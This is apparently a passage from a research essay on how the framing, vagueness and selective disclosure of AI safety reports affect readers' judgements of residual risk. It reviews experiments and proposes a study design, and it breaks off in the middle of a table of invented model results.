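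Peters and colleagues tested only a change of tense, so their results don't show how much it would help to add the count and mention the test set. An intermediate version, "the model refused the harmful requests we tried", would be false here because of the 20 failures. An experimenter could instead compare "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests" with "the model refused 98% of the harmful requests we tried". Both give the same rate, but the first extends it to requests outside the test. If Peters and colleagues' results carry over, specialists would notice that difference more than legislators or customers.

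When asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium effect, 64% of the people who chose a wording preferred "this study suggests", and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. An earlier study (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that language models replaced qualified claims with generics when they summarised scientific texts. A chatbot could therefore summarise a developer's careful "refused 980 of the 1,000 requests we tried" as "refuses harmful requests". The tendency varies between models, as DeepSeek-V3.1 never chose the generic more than a small share of the time.

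### "We found no evidence of"

A developer can also write "we found no evidence that the model helps people make weapons". This describes the result of a search, and how reassuring it is depends on how likely the search was to find something. Let h be the chance, before the search, that the model has the dangerous ability, and s the chance that the search would detect the ability if it were there. If the search never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model has the ability after a search finds nothing is

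h(1 − s)/(1 − hs)

A developer can truthfully say "We found no evidence" after a thorough search, a weak search or no search at all. Suppose h is 20%. Finding nothing in a thorough search, with a 90% chance of detection, reduces h to about 2.4%. Finding nothing in a weak search, with a 30% chance of detection, reduces it only to about 15%, and not searching leaves it at 20%.

Some writers also say "no evidence" when a difference falls just short of statistical significance, although such a result may be weak evidence that the difference exists. A reader of a safety evaluation could take "no evidence of harm" as proof that there is no harm. Many readers of Jankowski and colleagues' plain Naranex abstract seem to have interpreted its nonsignificant result this way.

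If Sanford and colleagues are right that a denial brings to mind the thing denied, "no evidence that the model deceives its users" may also have the opposite effect, making readers think of deception when they otherwise wouldn't have. They may reasonably infer that someone had a reason to check, too.

Neither Moxey and Sanford's continuation tasks nor Peters and colleagues' ratings included the phrase "no evidence", so they can't show which reaction to it is more common. Researchers could test this directly by describing either a thorough or a weak search to readers and reporting its result as either "we found no evidence of harmful answers" or "we saw no harmful answers". The thorough search should reassure readers more under both wordings. If that difference were smaller with "no evidence", the phrase would be making readers pay less attention to the quality of the search.

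Developers can avoid much of the problem by describing the search and what it could have missed. For example, a developer could use the rule of three to write, "We made 300 independent attempts and saw no harmful answers. A failure rate of up to about 1% would still be consistent with this result."

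## Experts who choose between numbers and words, and the policymakers who read them

Researchers picked the wording in the experiments on verbal probabilities and quantifiers, but in real reports, someone who knows the result picks it, often with an interest in how readers respond. In the economics working paper *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) tested writers and readers in the same study. Social scientists described the results of real policy studies to government policymakers, using a number or a phrase, and the researchers varied what the scientists stood to gain.

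### Paid to inform or paid to persuade

The 145 social scientists, three-quarters of them in tenure-track jobs, each described two published studies from a set of six. Every study measured a policy's effect in percentage points. The effects ranged from 1.2 points, for a letter that raised health insurance take-up, to 13.8 points, for a housing programme.

For each study, the scientist prepared two messages. One gave the effect as a number, and the other used one of twelve words or phrases, from "nonexistent" to "enormous". The scientist then chose which message to send. The researchers followed that choice half the time and otherwise picked a format at random, so the scientist had reason to take care over both messages.

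Some scientists' goal was to inform the policymaker accurately, and they could win $10 if the policymaker's estimate came within one point of the true effect. The others had to imagine being the study's author and wanting a government grant or the policymaker's attention. Their chance of winning the $10 equalled the policymaker's estimate, so an estimate of 8 points gave them an 8% chance.

The scientists paid for accuracy chose words over numbers 12.5% of the time, compared with 41% for those paid to persuade. The adjusted difference is 29 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 40. The money at stake was tiny, since pushing an estimate up by three points was worth 30 cents on average. The imagined role may have mattered more than the payment, but the experiment changed both together, so it can't separate their effects.

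### What the 49% compares

Thaler and colleagues converted phrases into numbers by asking 22 other researchers what effect size people would take each phrase to mean. The answers depended on the subject. "Substantial" meant 2 points for customers switching savings accounts and 8 points for defendants turning up in court.

The table compares scientists paid to persuade with scientists paid for accuracy. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

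| Outcome | Increase under persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect stated in numbers | 13% | 4% to 23% |
| Effect implied by words | 49% | 28% to 73% |
| Policymakers' estimates | 22% | 1% to 48% |

The 49% figure compares persuaders' words with the words of scientists paid for accuracy. Readers of Policymakers Lab's short summary, *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, could easily misread it as meaning that words conveyed effects 49% larger than numbers did.

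By the 22 researchers' conversions, the accuracy group's words implied effects about a third smaller than the real ones, and the persuaders' words were about right on average, so the 49% difference does not mean that the persuaders' words overstated the truth by 49%. Thaler and colleagues suspect that the 22 researchers expected small effects, so the conversions may be too low. The gap between the two groups of scientists is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how far either group was from the truth.

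The persuaders rarely used the most extreme words, choosing "very large" and "enormous" only 4 percentage points more often than the accuracy group. Mostly they avoided words such as "tiny" and "modest", which fell from 44% of messages to 17%, and used words such as "considerable" and "substantial", which rose from 31% to 54%. A reader would find it hard to prove any one of these choices wrong.

The 66 policymakers, mostly civil servants, worked in five countries. About three-quarters had taken part in decisions about adopting policies. They knew that some scientists had an incentive to persuade, but not whether the scientist whose message they read did. Their estimates were 2.2 points higher when the message came from a scientist with that incentive (p = .030).

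It is less certain that words persuaded readers more than numbers did. Among the 57 estimates based on persuaders' messages, those made after reading words were 3.3 points higher than those made after reading numbers (p = .095), or 23% higher on the proportional measure (p = .307). Part of any gap would also arise because the scientists who preferred words slanted them more.

### Avoiding a false number

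Thaler and colleagues' explanation is that writers switch to words because they dislike stating something false. Suppose an event has a 57% chance and the writer wants it to seem likelier. Writing "66%" would be a lie, but "probable" could honestly describe 57%, even if most readers take it to mean about 70%. Using the word gives the writer what economists call plausible deniability.

In their model, the true value is θ and the reader's estimate is a. The writer's payoff is

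αa − β(a − θ)² + γ (if the message is compatible with θ)

Here α is the gain from each point added to the estimate, β is how much the writer dislikes misleading the reader, and γ is the value of deniability. If γ is zero, the payoff is greatest where α − 2β(a − θ) = 0, so the writer aims for an estimate of θ + α/(2β). Exaggerating by that amount raises the payoff by α²/(4β) compared with telling the truth. If γ is greater than α²/(4β), a writer who has to use a number will give the true one.

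A sufficiently vague phrase lets the same writer exaggerate by α/2β and keep γ as well. However, readers interpret such a phrase less consistently, which bothers a writer who cares about readers' accuracy. When phrases are that vague, writers in the model may choose an honest number, an exaggerated number or an exaggerated phrase, but never an honest phrase. This prediction is too strict, since people also use words to be understood, and some scientists paid for accuracy preferred words.

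The rise in the use of words from 12.5% to 41% could partly reflect persuaders having less reason to be precise. Scientists had a good reason to send a number because they needed readers' estimates to be within one point, while persuaders lost nothing if readers guessed wildly. But persuaders also chose words more often when the true effect was small and they had more to gain from exaggeration. Each additional point of true effect made them 2.3 percentage points less likely to use words. The size of the effect made no detectable difference to scientists paid for accuracy.

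### The same choice among the public

Thaler and colleagues had first run a more abstract version with 500 pairs of American adults recruited online. A sender saw the proportion of red balls in a box and described the chance of drawing one to a receiver, who estimated it. Depending on the condition, the sender earned more if the estimate was accurate, high or low. Senders chose words over numbers 14% of the time when paid for accuracy, 35% when paid for high estimates and 40% when paid for low ones. The last case is closest to a safety report, because a developer would like the risk to seem low.

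Half of the senders chose between an exact percentage and a ten-point range instead. They used ranges 22% of the time when paid for accuracy and just over half the time when paid to persuade, which suggests that imprecision itself appeals to people who want to persuade. A sender who wants a 57% chance to seem higher can truthfully say "between 55% and 65%", whereas "60%" would be false. A developer has less freedom with a confidence interval, because a standard formula fixes both ends.

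In 28% of responses, senders slanted their word by more than three points but kept their number close to the truth. They did the reverse in only 2%. Some of the 28% may be due to rounding, since the list had only 13 phrases. On average, words weren't clearly more slanted than numbers (p = .11), and the extra slant came from senders who preferred to send words.

The behaviour looks deliberate. Senders who did better on a three-question arithmetic test shifted more towards words when trying to persuade, by 8.5 percentage points for each additional correct answer. A developer's technical staff would presumably score well on that test. In a survey, 84% of senders said they would prefer words to numbers in real life if they wanted to make lying easier.

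Receivers' estimates missed the true chance by much more when the sender was paid to persuade, especially after words.

| Sender's payment | Average error after a number | Average error after words |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 2.5 points | 8.7 points |
| To persuade | 12.9 points | 26.1 points |

Half of the receivers knew exactly how their sender would be paid, but this hardly helped them. They may have corrected slightly for the sender's interest when they read numbers (p = .097), but they showed no sign of doing so when they read words. They would have done better to shift their estimates against the sender's interest by 6 points after a number and 16 after words. Readers of a system card already know that the developer wrote it, and reminding them of the conflict of interest may add little.

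Even among the scientists paid to persuade, about three-quarters of the numbers were at most 10% above the true effect, so these results don't show that scientists usually exaggerate. Thaler and colleagues invited the scientists personally. The policymakers had volunteered for a university panel, so they probably like research evidence more than most officials do. Seven persuaders dropped out, compared with one scientist in the accuracy group, but the difference in word use is still 28 to 34 points after allowing for this.

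### What a missing result implies

A writer can also leave out an unfavourable result, which is called selective disclosure. In theory, this shouldn't mislead a careful reader. Suppose five developers have run the same test, with failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each can publish its true rate or stay silent, and readers don't know which developer has which rate.

If readers assume that a developer that doesn't publish its rate has the average rate of 3%, the developers with 1% and 2% gain by publishing. Readers can work this out, so they should expect the remaining developers to average 4%, which means the developer with 3% gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 4.5%, so the developer with 4% also publishes, and only the one with 5% has nothing to gain. A fully sceptical reader therefore assumes that any developer that doesn't publish has the worst rate.

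Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this prediction in a laboratory game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. In the example, if readers kept assuming 3%, the developers with 4% and 5% could stay silent and seem safer than they are.

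Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback. People may need to find out several times what was withheld before they learn to distrust an omission. Readers of system cards seldom find out, because omitted results usually stay unpublished.

Even perfect scepticism has limits if readers don't know whether the developer ran the test. Suppose half of a large group of developers haven't run it, and the other half are spread evenly over the five rates. The developers with 4% and 5% can then hide among the untested ones. The average rate among all the silent developers is

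(0.5 × 3% + 0.2 × 4.5%)/0.7 ≈ 3.4%

A reader who reasons correctly should assume 3.4%, which is still lower than the actual figures for the developers with 4% and 5%. A public list of the tests each developer has run, even without results, would stop those developers from passing as ones that had not run the test.

System cards are also harder to read sceptically than the messages in Jin and colleagues' game. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that each sender in that game had only one attribute to disclose or withhold. A developer runs many tests. If it runs 20 independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, on a model that is no safer than the last one, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant improvement. A reader who sees only that improvement can't tell that it was the best of 20.

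Leaving out a result is informative only if the decision to omit it depended on what the result was. Anthropic's executive summaries left out the rates for harmful requests whether the latest result was better or worse, so the omission reveals little about any one model. It would be more suspicious if a developer dropped a figure it had printed in every earlier card.

A developer required to disclose all its results could still publish them in a form that few legislators could interpret. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin made senders report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders used complex reports more than half the time, and profited because receivers systematically misread them.

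### A developer reporting on its own model

A developer, like the persuaders in these experiments, knows more than its readers and gains if they come away reassured. Its choice of format is therefore evidence in itself, much as the choice between equivalent frames can leak information. Suppose a policymaker thinks an expert is equally likely to be a persuader or an honest informant. Using the scientists' rates of 41% and 12.5%, learning that the expert chose words should raise the probability of a persuader to

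0.41/(0.41 + 0.125) ≈ 77%

Learning that the expert chose a number should lower it to about 40%. The same arithmetic doesn't apply directly to a developer that calls a risk "low", because the developer may have no number to give. A scientist who writes "substantial" has just seen the effect on a chart, but nobody has measured the probability of a catastrophe from misalignment. The suspicion is more reasonable when a developer has counted harmful answers but writes in the summary that they occur "somewhat more often".

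The scientists were also anonymous and dealt with each policymaker only once, whereas a developer repeatedly publishes cards under its own name. Concern for its reputation could make a developer more honest, but Thaler and colleagues note that it could also encourage vagueness, because readers can catch a false number more easily than a slanted word.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, give another reason to doubt that numbers are better for a forecaster's reputation. When forecasters gave an event a low probability, those who used a number kept more credibility if the forecast proved inaccurate, but those who used words kept more if it proved accurate. Developers mostly say that disasters are unlikely, and in most years they will appear to have been right. If the result applies to them, "very low" will usually be better for their reputation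 than "0.1%". Collins and Mandel also found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability. A release committee might therefore take "low" as advice to release the model.

The policymakers in the experiment could not consult critics or a second source. Readers of a system card can look for commentary by specialists, and sometimes for tests by outside evaluators, who may publish a result that the developer left out. Outsiders with access to the model and the requests can check a harmful-response rate of 2% by repeating the test, but they have no comparable way to refute "low". Policymakers Lab recommends that experts report numbers alongside words, which would at least give evaluators a figure to check.

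## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of these experiments, different wording changed readers' views, but the effects ranged from zero to most of the rating scale and were not all in the same direction.

| Experiment | Readers | What varied | Equivalent? | Outcome | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunsicker and colleagues | 468 people acting as deployers | Accuracy or error rates | Yes | Trust; choice of system | Trust higher with accuracy rates (d = 0.23); no clear effect on choice |
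| Vicente and Matute | 116 students | "80% correct" or "20% wrong" | Yes | Errors from following wrong advice | More with "80% correct", but unclear (d = 0.23) |
| Li and colleagues | 30 people, nearly all students | High chance of success or low chance of failure | Nearly | Trust in an automated car | No clear effect |
| McNeil and colleagues | 1,153 physicians, graduate students and patients | Chance of living or dying | Yes | Appeal of surgery | Substantially higher with living |
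| Peng, He and colleagues | 404 medical students | Survival or mortality | Yes | Preference for surgery | Higher with survival (d = 0.88 advising a patient, 0.25 choosing for themselves) |
| Perneger and Agoritsas | Over 2,500 doctors and patients | Survival or mortality | Yes | Thinking a new drug better | Higher with mortality (d = about 0.38 for doctors, 0.35 for patients) |
| Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor | Forensic clinicians | "20%" or "20 out of 100" | Nearly | Refusing discharge | More refusals with the count, perhaps twice as many |
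| SPIIN | 300 cancer researchers | Abstract with or without spin | No | Rated benefit | Higher with spin (d = 0.24) |
| Shinohara and colleagues | 567 primary care doctors | Overstated or plain conclusion | No | Rated benefit | No clear effect (d = −0.03) |
| Jankowski and colleagues | 297 people, mostly health students | Abstract with or without spin | No | Agreement that a drug is better | Median 6 out of 7 with spin, 1 without (nonsignificant result) |
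| Budescu and colleagues | 223 volunteers | "Very unlikely" with or without numbers | No | Estimated probability | 17% with numbers, 33% without |
| Wintle and colleagues | 924 members of the public | Likelihood phrases with or without numbers | No | Overlap with the official range | 66% with numbers, 32% without |
| Moxey and Sanford | People completing sentences | "Few" or "a few" | No | Writing about the absent MPs | 62.5% after "few", none after "a few" |
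| Peters and colleagues | 432 people and two language models | Generic or past tense | No | How widely a finding seems to apply | 0.36 points lower out of 5 with the past tense |
| Thaler and colleagues | 66 policymakers | Scientist paid to persuade or to inform | No | Estimated policy effect | 2.2 percentage points higher with persuaders |

### Why the positive frame does not always win

People who judge a single thing usually like it better in the positive frame. When they compare two things, which frame is more favourable seems to depend on the ratio between the numbers. Participants judged Perneger and Agoritsas's new drug more favourably in the mortality frame, which showed the larger relative change. In Peng, He and colleagues' experiment, participants favoured surgery more in the survival frame, where it doubled five-year survival, than in the mortality frame, where it reduced five-year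 deaths by only a quarter. Hunsicker and colleagues' deployers leaned slightly towards accuracy after reading error rates, which is consistent with this pattern.

This rule is based on existing results, so it needs to be tested on new ones. If it holds, reporting failure rates will make a model look worse when readers judge it alone but better when they compare it with a weaker predecessor.

### The average effect

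An older meta-analysis pooled 30 attribute-framing effects from experiments published between 1997 and 2003. On average, people rated things higher when they were framed positively, with a d of 0.26 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.34. But the effects ranged from −0.60 to 2.03, and 27% were in the opposite direction. Chance explains only about 16% of that variation. The published interval is too narrow because it assumes a single true effect. A plain average of the 30 effects gives about 0.40, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

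The published average is lower because it gives more weight to large studies. Small studies must therefore have reported larger effects on average, which is a common sign of publication bias, although small studies can also differ in other ways. Only two of the 51 papers in the full meta-analysis, which also covered other kinds of framing, were unpublished. The analysts calculated that 413 unpublished studies would be needed to overturn the attribute-framing result, but that calculation assumes the missing studies found no effect on average. It also doesn't show how much the published studies inflate the estimate.

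The same concern applies to later work. McDonald (2021) pooled experiments on moral judgements with nearly 50,000 participants and found an effect size of d = 0.50 when each person saw only one version, but also found evidence of publication bias. Freling, Vincent and Henard (2014), in *When not to accentuate the positive*, used only published articles, 107 in total. They conclude that attribute framing works best when the frame is as abstract or concrete as the reader's psychological distance from the event would suggest, the theory that Peng, He and colleagues applied to their medical students.

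Perneger and Agoritsas ran the largest test of equivalent frames in the table, surveying two separate samples, and found nearly the same effect in both. A d between 0.2 and 0.4 is a reasonable guess for the effect of a typical change of frame, but effects vary so much that it is a poor guide to any one document.

### Equivalent frames or emphasis

The table doesn't clearly show that changing the content of a text (spin) has a larger effect than changing only its wording (equivalent frames). Effects ranged from about zero to 0.88 for equivalent frames, and from about zero to 0.9 for spin if the trials with news stories are included. The texts and questions differed too much for these ranges to establish which has the larger effect.

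In Perneger and Agoritsas's experiment, switching from survival to mortality figures shifted doctors' judgements by 16.5 percentage points, while switching to the relative reduction, which omits the baseline risk, shifted them by 42. Omitting a fact therefore had a much larger effect than rewording it. A rule that requires developers to print the main counts would address this larger effect, even if they could still choose the frame.

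### Impressions or decisions

Wording seems to change impressions more easily than decisions. Hunsicker and colleagues found a difference in trust but no clear difference in the choice of system. Slovic and Monahan's clinicians gave much lower probabilities on one answer form than on the other, yet with both forms they chose to hospitalise the same share of patients against their will. A meta-analysis of experiments on food labels found a larger effect on attitudes than on intentions, where the effect was close to zero. The older meta-analysis doesn't allow this comparison, because all of its attribute-framing experiments measured ratings.

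Part of this pattern may be statistical. If readers' ratings follow a bell curve and the experimenter records only whether each rating is above or below the middle, detecting the same shift takes about 57% more people, because a yes-or-no answer discards information. A null result for decisions is therefore weaker evidence that framing has no effect than a null result for ratings from the same sample.

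One exception is that clinicians were more likely to keep Mr Jones in hospital after reading "20 out of 100" than after reading "20%". But the patients, drugs and AI systems in these choices were hypothetical or anonymous, and no participant in the studies in the table released a model or discharged a patient.

### Experts or lay readers

General expertise does little to protect readers from framing effects. Whether results were given as survival or mortality figures influenced doctors almost as much as patients, and spin influenced cancer researchers. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) suggests that knowing the usual value of the particular figure is what protects readers.

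In one study, 364 people, many recruited as basketball fans, rated a player who had either "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws. The fitted difference between the frames was 2.27 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for people who got none of six basketball quiz questions right, and 0.56 for those who got all six right. The same people also rated a medical treatment described by either its 85% survival rate or its 15% death rate. There the difference was about 2.4 points regardless of quiz score, so the people who knew more about basketball were not simply better at resisting framing in general.

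The evidence that basketball knowledge reduced the framing effect is modest (p = .036). In an unplanned analysis, the pattern appeared only among women, and men showed no framing effect at any quiz score. Still, if relevant knowledge does reduce the effect, that would explain why the doctors in Perneger and Agoritsas's study did no better than patients, since they couldn't have learned the usual death rate for an invented trial from their medical training.

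An AI specialist may be in the same position as those doctors. Developers choose their own test requests, and OpenAI builds its set around cases its models handle badly, so a specialist has no usual failure rate to remember. A specialist who has read the developer's last five cards would be better placed than one who knows only how language models work.

### One version or both

In nearly all of these experiments, each reader saw only one version. Li and colleagues showed everyone both frames on different trips and found no clear effect. In the older meta-analysis, the average effect for choices between gambles was similarly smaller when people saw both versions (0.18) than when they saw one (0.50). Only two of its attribute-framing effects came from people who saw both versions, and those were larger than average, so there is too little evidence to generalise.

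Readers who see both versions may notice that they mean the same thing. They may also realise that the experimenter is varying the wording deliberately, and so stop treating the wording as a sign of what a writer thinks. Either way, a small effect among these readers is poor evidence about a legislator who sees only one version.

Leong and colleagues cite work by Kreiner and Gamliel (2016) in which showing people both the positive and negative figures led to relatively favourable evaluations. Similarly, when the medical students advising a patient read both survival and mortality figures, their answers were closer to those of the survival group. If a developer prints "980 refused, 20 answered", readers may therefore be slightly more reassured than the midpoint between people who see only the refusals and people who see only the answers.

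### Positive associations

Irwin Levin and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation of attribute framing, which is that words bring positive or negative associations to mind and these influence the reader's judgement. "Refused" would make a reader think of a careful model, and "harmful answers" of a dangerous one. On this account, the effect does not depend on evidence, so it should persist even when readers know what rate is normal or know that the writer could not choose the frame.

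According to query theory, people who read "75% lean" look for favourable evidence first and therefore find more of it. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that query order reduces the effect of the frame on choice from a d of 0.92 to 0.39. This suggests the order of people's thoughts matters a good deal, at least in the kinds of choice the meta-analysis covers. Kreiner and Gamliel, in *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing*, contrast Levin's explanation with one based on attention, in which readers focus on the stated figure and neglect its complement. If this neglect causes the framing effect, printing the complement should reduce it.

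### What the choice of frame tells the reader

Sher and McKenzie (2006) offer a different explanation in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. They propose that writers tend to mention whichever outcome is more common than a reference point, such as its usual or expected level, and that readers pick up on this.

Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes a test in which people rolled a weighted die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those with one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those with five black sides. Three blacks is a lot for a die with one black side, so people mentioned it.

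A listener can use this habit. Suppose both dice are equally likely beforehand. After hearing "black came up three times", the probability that the die has only one black side is

0.83/(0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 70%

After a listener hears "white came up three times", the probability is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 21%. The two reports describe the same six rolls, but a listener should draw different conclusions from them.

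People do seem to draw such conclusions. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie had people pour half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started full. In follow-up questionnaires, participants showed no awareness of what the experiment was testing.

The frame can also reveal the writer's attitude. Sher and McKenzie described a research team to people as either brilliant or incompetent, with the same success rate in both cases. People were much more likely to report the team's successes when it was described as brilliant. A reader who sees a success rate therefore has some reason to think the writer admires the thing described.

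### Reading a number as "at least"

In a well-known problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option when they read that "200 people will be saved", but the gamble when they read that "400 people will die". David Mandel (2014), who studied this problem, proposed that people often read "200" as "at least 200".

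In Mandel's experiment, most participants read the number in the certain option as a minimum. To them, the option meant that at least 200 people would be saved in one version and that at least 400 would die in the other, so it was better in the first. The two frames were therefore not equivalent for these readers, and choosing differently between them was not inconsistent.

If readers of a safety report take its numbers to mean "at least", "refused 980" could mean 985 refusals, and "answered 20" could mean 25 harmful answers. This reading seems less natural for a finished count than for a forecast, because the evaluator has presumably counted exactly. It might matter more for a forecast such as "the safeguards will stop 98% of attacks".

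### Experiments that separate the explanations

The accounts predict different results in three situations.

| Explanation | Reader knows the usual rate | Both figures appear | Reader knows that the writer did not choose the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive associations | Effect remains | Effect weakens | Effect remains |
| Information from the writer's choice | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks, unless the order is a cue | Effect disappears |
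| "At least" | Effect remains | Effect disappears | Effect remains |

The results from basketball fans are relevant to the first situation, and they favour the information account. The experiments with dice and cups are also hard to explain by associations alone, because "black" and "white" are not good or bad outcomes for a die.

Leong and colleagues' other experiment tested whether the inference alone can produce a framing effect. Some of their 414 students read that a player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots and estimated what a typical player achieves. On average, students who read "made" thought typical players make 42% of their shots, while those who read "missed" thought they make 49%. The researchers passed each estimate to another student, who read both the "made" and "missed" figures for the player and rated his value.

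Students in the second group all saw the same description of the player, but those who received an estimate from the "made" group rated him 1.04 points higher on the scale from 0 to 10 (d = 0.40). Among students who just read one frame and rated him, ratings differed between the frames by 1.51 points (d = 0.81). The inference could therefore account for much of the ordinary effect. The remaining 0.47 points has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 1.6, so associations might contribute nothing or a great deal. The experiment also gave the second group a typical figure to use, and ordinary readers might form such an estimate without relying on it so heavily.

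The "at least" account is harder to apply when the description covers everyone. If readers learn that 200 people will be saved and 400 will die, all 600 are accounted for, so neither number is easily read as a minimum. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) traced some of the framing effect to versions that mention the good part of an outcome in one frame and the bad part in the other. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the work with 1,697 people closely matched to the US population, and the effect remained among the 477 who chose between fully described options. Reading numbers as minimums may explain part of the framing effect in the disease problem, but it can't explain all of it.

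The evidence supports the information account best for single figures, though it doesn't rule out an effect of associations. Neither account fully explains Holford and colleagues' food-label results. Which word was more favourable depended on the amount, so a word's associations can't simply raise or lower judgements by a constant.

### Whether the reader is mistaken

Psychologists have usually treated framing effects as irrational because the descriptions being compared are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie argue that this standard is wrong, and that logically equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision only if they are also *information equivalent*, meaning that the reader can learn nothing relevant from the writer's choice between them.

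Apply this to the 20 harmful answers. Suppose that half of a developer's results are worse than it expected. It reports failures for 60% of those and for 20% of the rest, and otherwise reports refusals. A reader who sees "20 harmful answers" should put the chance that the result was worse than expected at

0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

A reader who sees "980 refusals" should put the probability at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%, so readers can reasonably react differently to the two sentences.

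But what should they react about? A basketball recruiter wants to know whether a player is better than others, so an inference about typical players is directly relevant. Residual risk depends on how often the model will fail, and both sentences give the observed rate as 2%. Learning that the developer expected fewer failures is no reason to raise that estimate. If the developer had expected 1%, with as much confidence as 500 earlier requests would justify, combining the two would give

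(5 + 20)/(500 + 1,000) ≈ 1.7%

The hint should lower the expected failure rate slightly. It could still raise concern about other risks, because a developer surprised by its own model may have missed other problems. A reader who trusts the developer less after "20 harmful answers" may be right, but one who predicts 50,000 harmful answers in the next million comparable requests has probably made a mistake. The information account is a better defence of a change in trust than of a change in expected frequency.

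The inference also depends on correctly assuming how the writer chose the frame. If house style requires failure rates in every report, the frame provides no information about the result, and the chance that it is worse than expected stays at 50%. A reader who raises that chance to 75% has mistaken a convention for evidence. Anthropic reports harmless response rates mostly by convention, so a success rate in its next card would reveal little. Its switch to "undesirable responses" in early September was more informative because it broke the pattern.

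A developer's self-interest can reverse what its choice of framing implies. A developer that wants to advertise progress has reason to report failures when they have fallen sharply. If it reports failures for 60% of its better-than-expected results and 20% of its worse-than-expected ones, the chance that "20 harmful answers" is bad news is 25%. A reader who assumes the developer is candid would still put that chance at 75%.

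Writers choose frames to suit their aims. In the disease problem, people whom Sher and McKenzie told to argue for the certain option chose the "saved" wording more often than people told to argue for the gamble. Without such an instruction, 81% of those who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

Readers may be able to allow for a messenger's motives when they interpret a frame. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) had 73 pairs of students play a game in which one student, the messenger, chose a frame and the other guessed the reference point behind it. When both gained from a correct guess, the frames were informative and the guessers used them. When the messenger gained from a wrong guess, messengers stopped choosing frames by the reference point and guessers stopped drawing consistent inferences.

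Thaler and colleagues' receivers did much worse than the students, hardly correcting for a sender's interest even when they knew how the sender was paid. Two advantages may explain the difference. The students' interests were completely opposed in the second half of the game, which made distrust an easy rule to follow, and they got feedback after each of 32 rounds. The competitive rounds also always came after practice with honest messages. A customer reading a system card has interests that partly match the developer's, and seldom finds out whether an inference from the card's wording was correct.

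## How to test the question on AI safety reports

No experiment published by November 2026 appears to have randomised the wording of an AI safety report and then measured how much risk readers thought remained. Researchers have tested the layout of AI risk documents and the effect of warnings about chatbots. Those studies offer useful methods, but they did not compare equivalent framings of the same information.

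### Experiments on AI risk documents

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short card about an AI system with a full report. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each person read a card about one supermarket system and a report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system, and two of the researchers graded it from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had used.

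Emails received an average grade of 3.33 after the card and 2.12 after the report. All three groups wrote better emails with the card and took less time on average. But emails were graded on how specific and well argued they were, so a good argument for a bad decision could still get a high grade. Bogucka and colleagues don't report whether the card made people more willing to recommend a system. Emails also got marks for covering risks, benefits, data and safeguards, which the card sets out in labelled sections, so some of the improvement may come from following the card's layout.

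*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring a decision. It tested software, also called RiskRAG, that drafts a risk report for an AI model from the documentation of similar models and records of past incidents. In the main experiment, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two AI models, then read a risk report on each and could change their choice. They did this once with RiskRAG's reports and once with the risk sections of the models' existing documentation.

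With RiskRAG, 82% of developers changed their choice, compared with 76% with the ordinary documentation, a difference of two people in a group of 38. Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading. Rao and colleagues say that confidence fell further with RiskRAG, but the difference wasn't significant in any of the three groups. Participants also read about a real AI failure just before the risk reports, which could have lowered their confidence by itself. RiskRAG's reports listed different risks from the ordinary documentation, so the experiment varied the information as well as the format.

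Warnings have the same limitation, because a warning gives readers new information, whereas "980 refused" and "20 answered" describe the same result. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), for example, describes an experiment on messages about the risks of asking language models for health advice. The experiment measured trust and people's confidence in judging when to rely on a model.

### Building every version from one table

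The experimenter can keep the information constant by writing every version of the reports from one table of counts. The table below describes four invented models. The last two columns are for scoring, and readers don't see them. The ranges come from the Wilson formula.

| Model | Harmful requests | Refused | Harmful answers | Best estimate per million | Range the test supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
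| A | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 20,000 | 13,000–31,000 |
| B | 2,000 | 1,990 | 10 | 5,000 | 2,700–9,200 |
| C | 500 | 470 | 30 | 60,000 | 42,000–84,000 |
| D | 1,500 | 1,485 | 15 | 10,000 | 6,100–16,000 |

Each model's report comes in six versions, which combine three frames with two formats. For model A, the key sentence would be:

| Frame | Numbers | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
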